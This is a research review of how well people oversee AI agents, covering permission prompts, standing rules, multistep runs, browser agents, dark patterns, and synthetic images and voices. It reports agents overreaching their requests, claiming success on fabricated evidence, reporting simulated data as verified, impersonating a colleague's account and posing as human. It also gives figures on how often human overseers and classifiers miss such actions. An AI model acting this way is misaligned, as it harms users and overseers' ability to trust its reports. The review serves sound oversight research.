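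Fatigue is one possible cause, but habit may matter more. *The Fog of Warnings* found that people who had grown used to a frequent, harmless notification also paid less attention to a security warning that appeared only once, and were less likely to follow it. The paper attributes this to generalisation, in which people carry over a habit from one kind of message to another, rather than to fatigue. Permission prompts are especially prone to this effect because the prompt for a dangerous command looks almost exactly like the dozens of harmless ones before it.

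The fall from 17% to 5% may overstate the effect of repetition. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. In Wauters's game, players also missed more threats towards the end, but by then they were under time pressure.

### Plain descriptions and standing rules

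Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who don't work in software and gave them prompts in everyday language. Participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing their travel plans. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven went beyond those tasks, which Yan calls overreach. Examples include "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip" and "Read your recent bank transactions".

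One group of participants approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant to decide. The third group set a rule in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and actions outside the categories ran automatically.

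| System | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model review, with prompts | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Participants' own standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Participants who had to review every action blocked about 6% of the necessary ones, so they didn't reach 59.6% by rejecting everything. The second group's result also depended entirely on people, because the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

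The standing rules did worst because most of them still left participants to decide on each action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Under the "ask" rules, they reviewed 199 overreach actions and approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and no necessary ones, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". This was understandable, since they didn't know what would come up that day.

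Participants didn't always stick to their earlier preferences. Before the simulated day, all of them said how they would want an assistant to handle several kinds of action. In 56 cases, someone in the third group had answered "never" to a kind of overreach but then set an "ask" rule that covered it. When prompted, these participants approved 24 of the 56 actions.

It is less clear why the third group approved 67% of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. The people most opposed to an action could block it with a "never" rule, so those who saw the prompt may have been more willing to approve it. This can't fully explain the difference, because even if the third group had seen all 245 possible prompts and approved only the same 133, its approval rate would have been 54%. Perhaps people who have just set their own rules feel they have already dealt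 with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

Yan's assignment of people to groups was only partly random. After the initial recruitment, every new participant went into the standing-rules group to bring its size closer to the others. This doesn't seem to be why that group blocked less overreach than the people who approved actions one at a time. The difference was 20.1 percentage points in the full sample, after statistical adjustment, and 25 points among the 94 participants from the randomised stage, although only 16 of those 94 had set rules. The gap between standing rules and model review is less certain, because it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

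### Why the catch rates differ so much

People who approved every action caught 59.6% of the bad ones in Yan's study and 13.6% in Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic | Wauters | Yan |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Paid testers | Players of an online game | People outside the software industry |
| What they judged | Commands | Commands | Plain descriptions |
| Bad actions | One per session | About 34% | 7 of 18 |
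| Catch rate | 13.6% | About 67% | 59.6% |

Plain descriptions probably help, but they can't account for most of the difference, since the game's players caught about two thirds of the threats while reading raw commands. Session length doesn't explain much either, because although Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, Anthropic's testers caught 17% even early in their sessions.

Any difference in expertise would favour Anthropic's testers. The company's announcement describes them as professional testers, and a chart that Willison reproduces labels them developers, whereas Yan excluded anyone who worked in software. Neither group risked anything of its own.

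The share of actions that are bad could strongly affect how often people catch them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searching for targets in images missed 7% of them when targets appeared half the time and 30% when targets appeared 1% of the time. The odds of catching a target were nearly six times as high when targets were frequent. If the same factor applied to permission prompts, Anthropic's 13.6% would become about 47%.

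Yan's own results suggest that, beyond some point, a higher share of bad actions among the prompts doesn't help people catch them. Overreach made up 39% of the prompts for people who saw every action and 70% for people with the model reviewer. The second group caught slightly less of it, even though they had fewer prompts to deal with. Rarity may reduce detection mostly when bad actions are very rare, as they were for Anthropic's testers, who had seen no dangerous commands before the one used to test them.

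Participants' expectations also differed. Yan told people that their job was like supervising a new assistant. Before they started, they answered eight questions, five of which described an assistant doing something the user hadn't asked for, such as buying an optional extra or reading private messages. The game's players knew they were looking for threats, while Anthropic's testers thought they were there to code. In Braz and colleagues' experiments, reviewers who knew to look for security flaws likewise found far more of them.

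So people probably catch more bad actions when they expect some, either because they were warned or because they have just seen one. These experiments can't separate the two causes, since the studies with warnings also had many bad actions. Someone using an agent at work is usually more like Anthropic's testers, with a job to finish and no particular reason to suspect the next prompt.

### Who decides which actions are bad

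One of the seven overreach actions in Yan's study was a call to the airport to confirm the user's flight. Of the 34 people who were asked to approve or reject every action, 30 (88%) allowed the call. Between 21% and 35% allowed each of the other six actions.

Yan counts the call as overreach because the user hadn't asked for it. But many people would be glad to have an assistant check their flight, and the 30 who allowed the call may have understood what they were approving. It was also the only one of the seven that the opening questions hadn't hinted at, so some participants may not have thought of it as a problem. A count of approvals doesn't show whether people failed to notice that an action went beyond the request or noticed and didn't mind.

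This one label affects the results. Without the airport call, the catch rate for people who approved every action rises from 59.6% to 67.6%.

Anthropic uses a different standard for a similar category, "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent "takes initiative beyond what the user would approve". By that definition, the airport call is overeager only for the few users who would have refused it. The same command can also be harmless for one user and harmful for another. The game's players split almost evenly over `cat ~/.zshrc`, which displays a user's personal settings. Some programmers keep passwords in that file, but players can't tell from the prompt whether this user does.

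The choice of standard affects classifiers even more. Li, Khabra and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers and counted a call as bad if it went beyond what the user had already authorised. By that standard, Anthropic's auto mode stopped only 6 of 291 bad calls (2.1%). In one session, it let the agent delete a folder in a second project although the user had authorised work only in the first. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, but most of the difference between 2.1% and 89% probably comes from how a bad call is defined. Auto mode is meant to catch actions that are dangerous in themselves, and deleting a folder is ordinary for a coding agent.

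## Experiments on multistep trajectories

An overseer who judges every tool call correctly can still miss a bad outcome, because some faults lie in how an agent's steps fit together. Some of these faults come from hidden assumptions. When a request leaves something open, the agent has to choose, and it may not tell the user what it chose. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, give the example of an agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset, which may be sensible but changes which people the analysis describes. They also planted 500 silent defects in software projects, each changing some documented behaviour.

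Agents can also carry an early error forward. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI travel agent that recorded nightly room prices as totals for two nights. A later check corrected the budget for food and activities but not the lodging total. Across the paper's 1,140 failed runs, the median number of steps after the one that introduced an error was 48.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar delay in 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. The decisive error typically came at step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble appeared only around step 16. In one run, a command to move into the project's folder failed silently. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong folder, and the first error message appeared at step 23.

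Finally, harmless steps can add up to harm. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer records, reads some emails, saves the data to a file and emails the team. Each step looks normal, but the email to the team includes the customers' raw data. An overseer who looks only at the last step sees the agent sending the email that the user asked for.

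### The arithmetic of 100 steps

If an overseer judges each step correctly with probability 0.99 and her mistakes are independent, her chance of judging 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to agents. With accuracy *p* per step, an agent's chance of a flawless run falls to one half after about ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points in accuracy allows about ten times as many steps.

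Mistakes are rarely independent, though, because an overseer who misunderstands the request will misjudge every step that depends on it. Suppose she misunderstands one task in ten, judges 10% of the steps in that task wrongly, and makes no mistakes on the other nine. Her accuracy is still 99% per step, but she now has a 90% chance of judging a 100-step trajectory perfectly. When she fails, she makes about ten mistakes. Her accuracy may also fall during a long review, as people's attention to permission prompts does.

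Agents' errors cluster too. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and inserted wrong totals into the history. The more errors a model's earlier answers contained, the more it made later, although models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this.

The 37% also doesn't measure how often oversight succeeds. Many errors do no lasting damage. Zhao and colleagues found that in 71% of successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. If an overseer misjudges a step that the agent later repairs, the misjudgment does no harm. But even judging every step correctly won't reveal a leak that arises only from the combination of steps.

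### Checking an agent that uses a browser

In February 2026, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published three Microsoft Research studies of how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company and were already familiar with AI agents.

The study began with the agent's existing display, which lists every action with explanations, summaries and screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again.

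| Task | Attempts that ended wrong | Example of what went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three items, but the cart held two |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the relevant section |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find |

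Six participants received an answer to the aquarium question that was based on an estimated price. Three of them noticed the estimate, but none of the three reached the right answer. Only two of the 12 participants noticed the agent's assumption that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price.

Some participants noticed an error and accepted it, so these figures don't measure how often people noticed errors. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and thought that was "probably good enough". The aquarium's prices also varied by day, so participants could reasonably disagree about how to do the calculation.

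The researchers then tested three shorter summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time on a wrong answer |
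|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The recognition rates for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments. Each summary came with its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the specification may have had easier errors. People also spent longest on it. The ranking of the summaries is therefore weak evidence. A more informative result is that participants missed at least a third of the wrong answers with every summary, even though their only job was to look for them.

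In the last study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged answers using both this interface and the old display, and had about five minutes for each answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The whole gain came from two right answers that they had rejected with the old interface.

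Participants who found an error took 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one, but the study was so small that this difference could be due to chance. Participants who missed an error were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The researchers had written the lists of requirements by hand and ticked off a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. Some of the green ticks therefore repeated the agent's errors.

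### Why a reasonable process misled people

Six of the 12 people who tested the summaries defended a wrong answer by pointing to the agent's method. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable".

The agent's process was often reasonable. To work out the savings on aquarium passes, anyone would look up the prices, multiply the cost of daily tickets by four and subtract the cost of the passes. The plan looks the same whether the agent finds the child's price or makes it up. A sensible plan is therefore weak evidence of a right answer. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and it follows a sensible plan for 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. A sensible plan then raises the probability of a right answer from 50% to only 53%.

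The flowchart probably made this worse because it showed the plan but not how the agent had carried out each step. The full record contains those details, but participants found it too long and repetitive to review comfortably. Many checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. They also had trouble judging what the agent had left out. One participant, who trusted the agent to have searched thoroughly, said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong".

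Looking at the process did help when the agent had skipped a whole step. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required.

### Watching an agent meet manipulative designs

People can also watch an agent while it works. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this protects them from dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box that agrees to data sharing. They built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing the other eight. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

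According to the paper's text, supervision made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks. Its table shows better avoidance in ten tasks, no change in four and worse avoidance in two. The count of 14 seems to include the four ties, in which everyone avoided the manipulation both alone and with the agent. Average avoidance across the tasks rose from 72% to 85%. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a task's result by about nine percentage points.

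The agent was partly responsible for this result. In an earlier test without supervision, Operator avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask for confirmation in the other five. In those five, people avoided the manipulation 33% of the time on their own and still only 54% of the time with the agent. Well-timed requests for confirmation may have helped, since participants nearly always examined an action when the agent asked about it.

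Participants also tended to stop a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This protected them from manipulations they hadn't recognised, but left the task unfinished. Participants in an experiment lose nothing by giving up, whereas someone who needs the purchase might let the agent continue.

Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases after watching the agent, compared with 59% after working alone. Part of this difference may be harmless, because an agent that avoids a trap leaves its user less to notice. But several participants admitted that they had looked only at the item the agent selected. "I did not even see other ones," said one. Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags and realised only later, after returning to the site, that they might be too small.

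Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent made its choices. Tang and colleagues suggest that this guessing took their attention away from the web page.

### Evidence that no agent used

The record of a failed run often contains a warning that the agents ignored. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. No agent acted on this evidence in 60 of those 68 runs (88%). In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. In one run, an agent assigned to verify some gyms noted that their distances were "simulated" and still reported them as verified.

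An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action without correcting the underlying false belief.

The 88% figure overstates how often agents ignore such evidence in general, because the sample contains only failed runs. If an agent acts on a warning and fixes the error, the run may succeed and be left out of the sample. Zhao and colleagues found that agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones.

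The analysis also relied on an AI model, Claude, to read the runs, and no human checked its judgments about the evidence. Humans had labeled where the decisive mistake occurred in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of the label in 59% of those runs.

The 72% is encouraging for human overseers, who could have caught many of these errors from the record alone. But an overseer can tell which message matters only in hindsight. Successful runs may also contain many apparent contradictions, which Wang and colleagues didn't count, so an overseer who investigated every one might raise many false alarms.

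### Judging the process and judging the result

People agree more about whether a run succeeded than about where it went wrong. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of graduate students judged whether an agent had completed its task and agreed on 89–99% of runs, depending on the agent, with a kappa between 0.77 and 0.88. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), trained annotators marked which steps contained errors, and their kappa was 0.54.

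Finding the step where an error began is even harder. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators studied the same failed run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. Zhao and colleagues report much better agreement on their labels, with a kappa of at least 0.78. However, their runs were shorter, and both annotators started from the same AI-written draft, which probably made their answers more similar.

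Judging the process also takes longer. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged about 65,000 tokens. At 240 words a minute, a person would need more than three hours to read one. *SearchAuditor* used a model to suggest where the errors might be, and people checked its suggestions. Reviewers for *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which used shorter runs, spent 8 to 12 minutes on each.

A reviewer who checked the process and rejected every run that contained an error would also have rejected 71% of the successful runs in Zhao and colleagues' study.

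Sharma, Barke and Zorn warn in *Willful Disobedience* that judging only the result can miss unsafe tool use and broken rules. It also fails if the overseer relies on the agent's report of the result. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence. The overseer has to check the result herself, for example by opening the shopping cart or the project folder. If the agent has already sent an email or spent money, she may learn of the problem too late to undo it.

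| Fault | Judging the result | Judging the process |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes up a ticket price | Works if the overseer looks up the price herself | Works if she reads that step, but not if she reads only the plan |
| The agent emails customers' raw data with a summary | Fails if she checks only that the summary arrived | Works if she connects the email with the files the agent read |
| The agent makes an error and repairs it | Correctly accepts the work | May wrongly reject it |
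| The agent claims success without doing the task | Works if she inspects the actual outcome | Works if the record shows that the agent skipped the work |

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends measuring single steps for rules that an agent must never break, such as a ban on sending out secrets, and measuring whole runs to decide whether a high-risk system is ready for release. An overseer could similarly check the result against the request and read only the steps where the agent changed something outside itself.

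Wang and colleagues describe a case where giving the overseer a list of the agent's changes would have worked well. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague and waited 81 turns for a reply. Checking the result would have shown that the agent never got the code, but not that it had renamed an account. Of the 201 events in the record, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. An overseer with a list of those two changes could have checked both in a minute.

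## Experiments on images and audio

People easily confuse three questions about a picture or recording from an agent. Suppose the traveller's agent sends her a picture of a hotel room. She may want to know whether an AI made it, whether it shows the room accurately, and whether the room is the kind she asked for. Where the picture came from doesn't determine whether it is accurate, and an accurate picture may show a double room when she asked for a single.

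Most experiments on images and audio test only whether people can tell that an AI made them. The results are relevant when pictures or voices are offered as proof, but an overseer can learn little from them about how often she would notice a misplaced pin on a map, and nothing about whether she would detect messages hidden in pixels or sound.

### Real and synthetic pictures

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-made text, images or voices from human ones. In 17 studies, with 2,285 people, the researchers weren't confident that people could beat chance, and accuracy ranged from 28% to 67%. In six, with 916 people, the researchers concluded that people could beat chance, and accuracy ranged from 61% to 100%. In the other seven, with 336 people, the researchers drew no clear conclusion, and accuracy ranged from 54% to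 78%.

Most of the review's 34 results are for text (24), with seven for images and three for voices. Twelve of the 30 studies had 21 judges or fewer, and the 100% figure comes from two poetry critics. Ramos counts each judge as one observation, so with 20 judges even 65% accuracy would be statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

One small study in the review suggests that people are much better at telling whether they are chatting with a person or an AI if researchers warn them beforehand that it might be a chatbot. Participants were right 85% of the time with the warning and 52% of the time without it.

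People did far better in a large experiment with portraits. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) asked 1,664 adults to judge 20 portraits each, and the participants were right 85.2% of the time. Accuracy was lower, at 64.8%, in Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef's *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which used the kind of photographs that people submit in insurance claims and consumer disputes. It was only 54% in Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025).

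| | Kim and Kim | Tan and colleagues | Pavão |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,664 | 136 | 165 |
| Pictures | Portraits | Damage, receipts, deliveries | Men and women in everyday scenes |
| Generators | ChatGPT-4o, Imagen 3 | Six, including Gemini-3-Pro-Image | Midjourney v7 |
| Catch rate | 84.7% | 65.4% | 51.8% |
| False alarm rate | 14.3% | 35.8% | 44.2% |

The choice of generator could explain most of the gap in accuracy between the portrait study and Pavão's. Tan and colleagues' participants caught 93.0% of the pictures from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, and that difference of 44.5 percentage points is larger than the gap between the two studies. The portraits came from generators available in July 2025, so people would probably do worse on today's. Pavão also ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results, as someone trying to deceive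 people would.

The subject of the picture also affects how often people are wrong. Tan and colleagues' participants called 51.3% of the real receipts synthetic, but only 27.5% of the real photos of product defects. In the portrait study, people who checked the texture or looked for a painting-like appearance were more accurate, but these clues may not help much with receipts.

Differences between participants are a weaker explanation. Accuracy on the portraits fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to about 66% among those in their sixties, and people using a computer scored 3.65 points higher than people using a phone. But Pavão's participants scored lowest, even though Pavão recruited them mainly through personal and professional networks and social media and expected them to know more about AI than most people do.

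The portrait study also gave people four practice pictures with feedback, which may have helped. In all three experiments, about half the pictures were synthetic, and participants knew that some were. An insurance company would see a much smaller share. If one claim photo in 20 were synthetic and the company's staff did as well as Tan and colleagues' participants, only about 9% of the photos they rejected would be synthetic.

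### Vision models and groups

Some AI models now do better than people on the portraits. *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 198 of them. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. It caught about 87% of the AI portraits and flagged about 1.5% of the real ones. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 AI portraits but also flagged 22.7% of the real ones. The worst model scored 58.3%.

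The models were less consistent than these scores suggest. The researchers gave each model four labelled examples before the test, then repeated the test with different examples. On average, about a quarter of a model's answers changed at least once across six runs, partly because of random variation.

Older models made the opposite mistake to Claude Fable 5 on the evidence photos. The four that Tan and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, accepted every real photo but caught an average of only 44% of the synthetic ones, and 5.9% of those made by Gemini-3-Pro-Image. An overseer could have trusted these models when they called a photo synthetic, but should have given little weight to their judgment when they called one real. People and models tended to misjudge different pictures, so using both could catch more fakes than either alone.

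Groups sometimes judge whether media is AI-generated better than individuals do. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, studied a Reddit forum where members post pictures and videos and others guess whether an AI made them. On 285 posts with a known answer, the forum's overall verdict was right 72.3% of the time, compared with 66% for individual comments that gave reasons.

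Adding opinions didn't always help. If three commenters were each right 66% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 73% of the time. But the majority was right on only 45% of the 20 posts with three such comments. Members leaned towards calling things AI, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most voters share. The majority was right on 85% of the 27 posts with four or more such comments, although these may have been easier cases.

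A group can also benefit when one member finds a picture's original source. Only 3.9% of the comments that gave reasons cited outside evidence of where a picture came from, such as a reverse image search, but 20.6% of the forum's discussion summaries included such evidence. Most of the summaries concerned posts whose authors didn't know the answer, so members had more reason to look it up.

### What a verdict of "real" leaves open

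Correctly judging whether an evidence photo is real or synthetic may not settle the dispute. Each synthetic picture imitated the content of a real one, such as a phone with a cracked screen. The customer's phone could be cracked even if the picture is synthetic, and knowing that a picture is real doesn't establish whose phone it shows or when the phone broke.

A chart can mislead even if everyone knows where it came from. Suppose the agent draws a bar chart of two hotels with guest ratings of 8.4 and 8.8, and starts the axis at 8.2. The second bar is three times as tall as the first, although the rating is less than 5% higher. The traveller can discover the distortion by reading the axis. If the agent has swapped the two hotels' ratings, nothing in the chart shows the error, and she has to look the ratings up.

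Checking edited photographs and medical scans requires other kinds of evidence. If the agent removes a building site from the view outside the hotel, the surest check is to compare the picture with the original or with another photograph of the street. If an AI reports that a chest scan shows no tumour, the overseer needs medical training, and perhaps further tests, to judge the scan. Knowing that the scan came from a real patient doesn't help her. A score of 85% on portraits therefore can't predict how many misleading charts, altered photographs or misread scans the same people would catch.

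How easily someone can check that a picture does what the user asked depends mostly on how precise the request was. The traveller can easily check that a map marks both the hotel and the conference venue, but people can disagree about what counts as "a clear map", just as they can about "a good hotel". Experiments in which people judge only whether an image is real or AI-generated don't measure either kind of judgment.

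### Cloned voices

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, often made from a short recording. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used clones of 220 people's voices and had 300 listeners judge whether single recordings were real or AI-generated. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested clones and synthetic voices that didn't imitate anyone. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) used clones of four newsreaders.

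| Experiment | Listeners | Synthetic voices caught | Real voices rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 300 | 60.8% | 32.6% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 50 | 42% | 38% |
| Lavan and colleagues, invented voices | 50 | 59% | 19% |
| Gohsen and colleagues, newsreader clones | 30 | 63% | 30% |

Lavan and colleagues' listeners could barely distinguish clones from real voices. The researchers had cut breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have removed useful clues. Ramos counts this study among the six in which people beat chance, but listeners clearly did so only with the invented voices.

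The false alarm rate also depended on what else people heard. Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 human recordings in both experiments. Listeners mistook 19% of them for AI when the other voices were invented and 38% when the others were clones. As convincing clones become more common, people may doubt genuine callers more often.

The lowest accuracy comes from a small experiment on scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, by Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), 22 people judged 16 recordings and were right 37.5% of the time. The human recordings came from just two speakers, who read scripts with "um" and "uh" written in, so they may have sounded unnatural. The result suggests that hesitations are a poor clue, but it is weaker evidence that people generally do worse than chance.

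A mild distraction made little difference to how well people told real voices from cloned ones. Gohsen and colleagues' participants were right 68% of the time when they only listened, and 66% when they also had to watch a series of digits and press a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. But 19 of the 30 found doing both tasks no harder, so the result is weak evidence about someone who takes a call while driving. Some participants called a recording fake because the news in it sounded implausible, although the real and cloned versions used the same words.

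Short training doesn't reliably help people detect fake voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in which hearing examples of fakes beforehand improved detection only slightly. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake voices but didn't make their answers more accurate.

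### Recognising who is speaking

An overseer who takes a call may care more about who is speaking than how natural the voice sounds. Barrington and colleagues played pairs of recordings to a second group of 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said they came from the same person about 80% of the time.

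Clones seem less convincing in Tang and Groh's *VIPBench* (2026), in which 1,290 listeners made almost 125,000 such comparisons. Listeners judged a clone and its real speaker to be different people in 41% of responses, but they also judged two real recordings of one person to be different people in 31%, so cloning added only ten percentage points. The recordings came from interviews and podcasts, where the same person can sound quite different from one occasion to the next. Listeners also mistook two different people for the same person in 26% of responses.

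In most of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener couldn't name the speaker. It is less clear how well people detect a clone of someone they know. *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (2026), a pilot study, found that listeners gave lower similarity scores to the voices of people they knew than to those of strangers, perhaps because they noticed finer differences. But Gohsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants heard a clone of a professor they knew and judged it correctly only 37% of the time. Listeners in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) often recognised a familiar person from a clone. Recognising a voice is therefore weak evidence that its owner is on the line. The traveller has never even heard the hotel manager, so she would do better to hang up and call the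 hotel's published number.

### Speech that happens in real time

People may find a live AI easier to spot than a recording. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026), 200 people each had a video call with an AI agent instructed to pose as human. Afterwards, 80.5% said they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI, and 1% said they never had. However, the question was how long it had taken them to realise, which revealed that the agent was an AI. Many mentioned unnatural movements, which they couldn't have seen on a phone call. The agents also took 3.8 seconds on average to reply, compared with about a quarter of a second in ordinary English conversation, but developers will probably shorten that delay.

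Speech is also harder to approve than a written message because a caller expects an immediate answer, while an email can wait as a draft. The agents in these calls spoke an average of 987 words each. An overseer reading at 240 words a minute would need about four minutes to read all of this before the agent said it. This would add roughly 11 seconds of silence before each of the agent's turns, and most callers would hang up.

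If the overseer listens instead, she hears each sentence at the same moment as the other person. She can interrupt or correct the agent, but she can't stop the hotel from hearing a wrong arrival date. One agent told a participant not to hang up and then gave them a made-up code for claiming payment. An overseer listening in could have corrected the code only after the agent had said it.

Approval works better for the actions that follow from a call than for each sentence in it. The traveller could let the agent discuss room prices freely but require her consent before it accepts one. This doesn't prevent harm from the words themselves, such as the agent reading out her card number.

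### Errors in the transcript

A transcript makes a finished call much quicker to check. The average conversation in the video-call study lasted about 13 minutes and contained about 1,660 words, which a person could read in seven minutes. But the transcript may not show whether "You can arrive at two" was an offer, a question or a sarcastic remark.

Transcription also introduces errors, which can be hard to see. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice-operated memory assistant, tested speech recognition at different levels of background noise. The error rate nearly doubled across these levels, but the software left out fewer than 0.27% of the words. Nearly all the extra errors were wrong words in place of the right ones. These are harder to notice than missing words, because a sentence with "fifty euros" in place of "fifteen euros" still reads normally.

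The log of a call may not even show what each side heard. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, warns that some systems log the agent's intended words, before software turns them into speech. If the other person misheard a price, the log would show the correct price followed by a puzzling reply.

Errors in AI summaries of speech are often omissions. Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the medical notes. *One note in three* (2026) cites an audit in which omissions made up 54% of one product's errors and 83% of another's, and a test of five products in which they made up 76%. A doctor who has just seen the patient may notice a missing symptom, but a colleague who reads the notes later can't. Reviewers also disagree about the quality of notes. When two people rated each of 220 emergency department notes, the correlation between their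 scores was 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Requiring quotations can expose some invented content. *Beyond WER* (2026) describes a system that must support important entries in a medical note with an exact quotation from the transcript or leave them blank. This makes the notes easier to check but less complete. Quotations also can't correct a mishearing, because they repeat any error in the transcript. *REMORA* similarly keeps the original wording beside each summary, but a reader who sees "fifty euros" in both places has no reason to doubt the price. If the system also keeps the recording and links each sentence to the matching moment, the traveller can replay the hotel giving the price.

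## Records, incidents and interviews

Logs and published records come from people doing their own work, with their own files and reputations at risk, but they seldom show what share of the bad actions those people caught.

### What approval logs can reveal

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are careful. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a harmful command. A user who rejects exactly the harmful ones approves 99.9% of prompts, and a user who never reads any approves 100%. The 3% of prompts that real users reject could include every harmful command or none.

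The rejected plans suggest that users read some of what an agent shows them. A plan is written in prose and covers the whole task, so a user can compare it with what she wanted. But many rejections are probably requests for a different approach, and the 39% doesn't show how often users notice a mistake in a plan.

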